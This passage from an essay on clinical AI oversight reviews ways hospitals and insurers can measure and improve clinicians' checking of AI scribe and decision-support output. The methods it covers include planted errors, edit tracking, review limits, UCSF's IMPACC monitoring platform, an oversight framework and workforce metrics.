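Sampling is a good way to find patterns, but it usually finds individual mistakes too late. That may be acceptable for a coach that offers encouragement, but less so for a prescription or a denial of coverage, where someone has to catch the error before it harms the patient and the law may require human review. In those settings, sampling can check the reviewers' work but can't replace it. Sampling spares clinicians a lot of monotonous reading, though those who review the samples may see mostly distressing or badly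 handled conversations.

### Tracking edits and overrules

Tracking what clinicians change or reject costs the least because the software already has most of the data. The software saves each draft and the signed version, compares them, and sorts the changes by content, such as medication or diagnosis. For recommendations, it records whether the clinician accepted or rejected each one and, ideally, why. Guo and colleagues point out that automated similarity scores are less useful because they give one number for a whole note without showing what changed.

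*KnowBench* (2026) proposes rating clinical AI by the share of its output that clinicians accept, but identifies automation bias as the main problem with this measure. In *Editing with AI* (2025), for example, doctors edited only 34 of 144 AI answers to patients' questions, and one left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong". Frequent editing doesn't guarantee quality either. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, physicians' edits worsened more of g-AMIE's diagnoses than they improved.

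Tracking proved more useful at Penda, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that reviews Penda clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert when it finds a serious problem. The researchers counted the visits that ended with the alert still red. At first, 35% to 40% of visits did, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, which suggests that those who could see them often overlooked or ignored them. Penda then made the tool more reliable and promoted its use. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. Clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%).

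The Penda result shows that tracking clinicians' responses can reveal when staff ignore a tool. It doesn't show that tracking helps people catch more AI errors, because at Penda the AI was checking the clinician. A clinician may also be right to leave an alert red, so a hospital that aimed for zero red alerts would be teaching its staff to obey the software.

User reports can reveal what kinds of mistakes an AI scribe makes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyzed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, some of whom praised the notes' accuracy while others had serious concerns about it. Such reports can't measure the share of errors that users catch, because users don't report errors they didn't notice.

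### Changing how clinicians review

A hospital can also try to make careful checking easier, for example by limiting the number of outputs a clinician reviews. It would time careful reviews, set a maximum per hour, and hire more staff or turn off some AI output when demand exceeds that maximum. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, slides for a National Academies workshop in April 2026, Lee contrasts the ideal of a "human in the loop" with a physician who reviews a note in five seconds while managing five other things. Scult and colleagues cite research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. These findings make a limit sensible but don't establish what it should be. Spending an extra minute on each of 1,000 drafts a month would add about 17 hours of work. Staff would probably like the slower pace, unless they had to review the remaining drafts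 at home.

Hospitals can also have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's. For example, a doctor enters a diagnosis, or a nurse enters an expected discharge date, and then sees the software's answer and makes a final decision. The hospital can then count how often clinicians change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and how often they do the reverse, as Rosbach and colleagues did with pathologists. This might also improve checking, because clinicians who have committed to an answer are more likely to notice that the AI disagrees. But they might also stick with a wrong first answer.

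Recording a judgment first makes little sense for a whole visit note, because writing the note twice would use up the time the scribe saves. A doctor could instead write the assessment and plan herself and leave the patient's history to the scribe. Slides by Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), include a comment from someone who works this way because "writing IS part of my process for critical thinking". Writing the assessment and plan may also preserve the part of the job that clinicians find most interesting.

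*Editing with AI* compared doctors writing answers themselves, editing an AI's answer, and telling the AI how to change its answer. Both ways of using AI produced higher-rated answers than writing alone, and raters judged the answers less harmful when doctors gave instructions than when they edited directly. However, the doctors found it hard to shorten answers by instructing the AI.

Software could also flag passages it rates as uncertain, such as a dose it may have transcribed incorrectly, so that clinicians check these first. A draft's wording is a poor guide to its reliability. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text in AI drafts, they added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. This suggests that flags are needed but doesn't show that they work.

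Flags could make checking worse if clinicians skim whatever the software hasn't marked. Suppose clinicians normally catch 50% of errors, but with flags they catch 80% of errors in flagged passages and only 30% of the rest. The flags then help only if flagged passages contain more than 40% of the errors. Omissions are a particular problem, since there may be no passage to flag. Too many flags would also add to the interruptions clinicians already complain about.

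Finally, clinicians could regularly work without AI, for example one day a week, and the hospital would compare their results with and without it on similar patients. The comparison can reveal a loss of skill, but regular work without AI may not prevent one. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did some procedures without AI, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. Patients treated without AI would also lose whatever benefit it brings. Clinicians may find the work duller too, as people in Wu and colleagues' experiments did when they went back to working alone.

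The table separates what researchers have tested from what is only plausible.

| Method | Tested | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Measures detection by screeners, and by clinicians in simulations | Keeps clinicians alert in everyday practice |
| Random second review | Finds errors in AI drafts | Leads staff to catch more of them |
| Sampling flagged cases | Finds more problems per case reviewed | Finds most of the problems |
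| Tracking edits and overrules | Shows when staff ignore a tool | Shows when they check less carefully |
| Limits on volume | Attention and accuracy can suffer with long or hurried work | A limit raises the detection rate |
| Own judgment first | Shows when AI changes people's answers | Makes people resist wrong advice |
| Flags on uncertain passages | Clinicians often make drafts less definite | Flags direct attention to errors |
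| Periods without AI | Measures unaided performance | Preserves skill |

### UCSF's monitoring platform

Most health systems do not monitor their AI tools continuously, according to *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, a panel at AMIA's medical informatics conference. UCSF is building a platform to do so, called IMPACC, with a $5 million gift it announced in *First Continuous AI-monitoring Platform in Clinical Care*. Yazdany's slides list six areas the platform covers: tool use, workflow, automation bias, deskilling, health professionals' experience and patients' experience.

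Monitoring these together could answer questions that separate studies can't. If burnout and checking both got worse in the same clinic, for example, managers might look for a staffing problem before blaming the software.

UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the hospital chose its measures for scribes. Staff collected candidate measures from the literature, and a panel of clinicians, researchers and data specialists rated each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. Measures advanced if they scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. Interdisciplinary groups then worked out the data sources and sampling for each.

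The feasibility threshold keeps the program practical, but it could exclude the measures that matter most for checking. A panel might rate planted errors 9 for importance but 4 for feasibility, and the hospital would then track edits instead. UCSF provides its final measures only by email on request, so outsiders can't easily see how it measures automation bias or deskilling.

The early results show why such monitoring is useful. Yazdany described a case in which she and her patient had decided to stop tacrolimus, an immune-suppressing drug, because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The average progress note at UCSF also grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, so physicians have more text to check.

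### The 2026 framework for human oversight

The framework by Gaube and colleagues can help a hospital decide what to fix. It grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. It lists three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The table applies each condition to the tacrolimus error and gives a possible way to test it.

| Condition | Question | Possible test |
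|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Can the physician see the transcript? | Inspect what the screen shows |
| She detects the relevant detail | Does she notice the word "continue"? | Plant similar errors |
| She interprets it correctly | Does she realize that it contradicts her decision? | Ask her about errors she missed |
| She is able to act | Does she have the skill and authority to change the note? | Count corrections that others reverse |
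| Action is feasible | Does she have time before the next patient? | Compare review time with her schedule |

A hospital that knows only that its detection rate is low might order more training, but that would do little if the physician never had the transcript or had 20 seconds per note. In *VITAL*, a framework for AI in drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) add that reviewers can't catch an earlier mistake that their screen doesn't show. For example, an insurance nurse who reads an AI summary may be unable to tell that it left out a test result.

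Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for recording who oversees what, and tried it in four fields, including medical diagnosis. In a hiring example, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and might each leave the work to the other. These trials show that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but they did not test whether using it in hospitals reduces harm to patients.

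### Learning and discipline

A hospital needs data on the clinicians who review AI outputs to know whether their checking protects patients, but this monitoring may make them feel watched. SullivanCotter found that physicians' commitment to their employer depends on trust in their clinical discretion, so a system that scores every edit could make some of them leave. If the most experienced reviewers leave first, the hospital's checking might become weaker.

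How a hospital uses data on checking probably matters more than how much it collects. When it plants errors in AI outputs to help clinicians learn, each clinician privately sees what she missed, and managers see the team's results. Managers can then ask whether the software, the schedule or the training is at fault. If the hospital uses the same scores for discipline, clinicians may protect themselves by making trivial edits, rejecting correct outputs or no longer reporting mistakes.

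Clinicians may also learn to recognize planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could start looking for the visual oddities of projected images instead of real threats. Similarly, a doctor who knows that planted errors usually involve doses could check every dose and nothing else. Her score on planted errors would rise, but she would miss as many real omissions as before.

A hospital must be free to act on poor performance, because a clinician who misses nearly everything is a danger to patients, but it can require better evidence first. Suppose anyone who catches five or fewer of ten planted errors gets a second set of 40, and the hospital intervenes only if they then catch 22 or fewer. About 0.5% of clinicians with a true detection rate of 70% would fail both rounds, compared with 15% who would fail the first. However, about half of clinicians with a true rate of 50%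 would also avoid intervention.

Airports may offer a middle course, since they respond to a low score first with retraining. But a screener who can't work until she passes a test is unlikely to see it as only feedback. Hospitals could make scoring less threatening by agreeing with staff in advance on who sees individual scores and what happens after a low one. They should also monitor management, by publishing how much time reviewers get and how often supervisors overrule them. naviHealth tracked how closely its coordinators followed the algorithm's estimates, but tracking how often they were right to depart from those estimates would have been more useful for patients.

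### Workforce figures to report with detection rates

A detection rate on its own can hide a fragile team. Hospitals and insurers could report four other figures with it:

- **Tenure:** the share of reviewers who have worked in the unit for less than two years
- **Vacancies:** the share of reviewer positions that are empty
- **Review time:** the median time per output, along with the time on the busiest days
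- **Freedom to overrule:** the share of reviewers' objections to the AI that lead to a changed decision

The table compares two invented insurance review teams. Each team had 100 planted errors to find, and the insurer counted an error as noticed when a reviewer objected to it.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors noticed | 70% | 70% |
| Reviewers with under two years in the unit | 15% | 45% |
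| Vacant positions | 4% | 18% |
| Median review time | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Objections that change the decision | 95% | 40% |

If objections to real errors have the same outcomes, Team A corrects about 67 of every 100 errors and Team B about 28. Team B also has more newcomers and empty positions, so it may struggle if the number of cases rises or a few experienced reviewers leave.

None of these figures has an obvious ideal value. Reviewers may be fast because the cases are simple, and a supervisor who accepts every objection would score 100% on freedom to overrule even if many of the objections were wrong. Independent clinicians should therefore recheck a sample of both successful and failed objections. Insurers could also compare turnover among reviewers who often object with turnover among those who rarely do. Much higher turnover among frequent objectors would be an early sign that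 the company is losing the people most willing to correct its software, though in a small team the difference could easily be chance.
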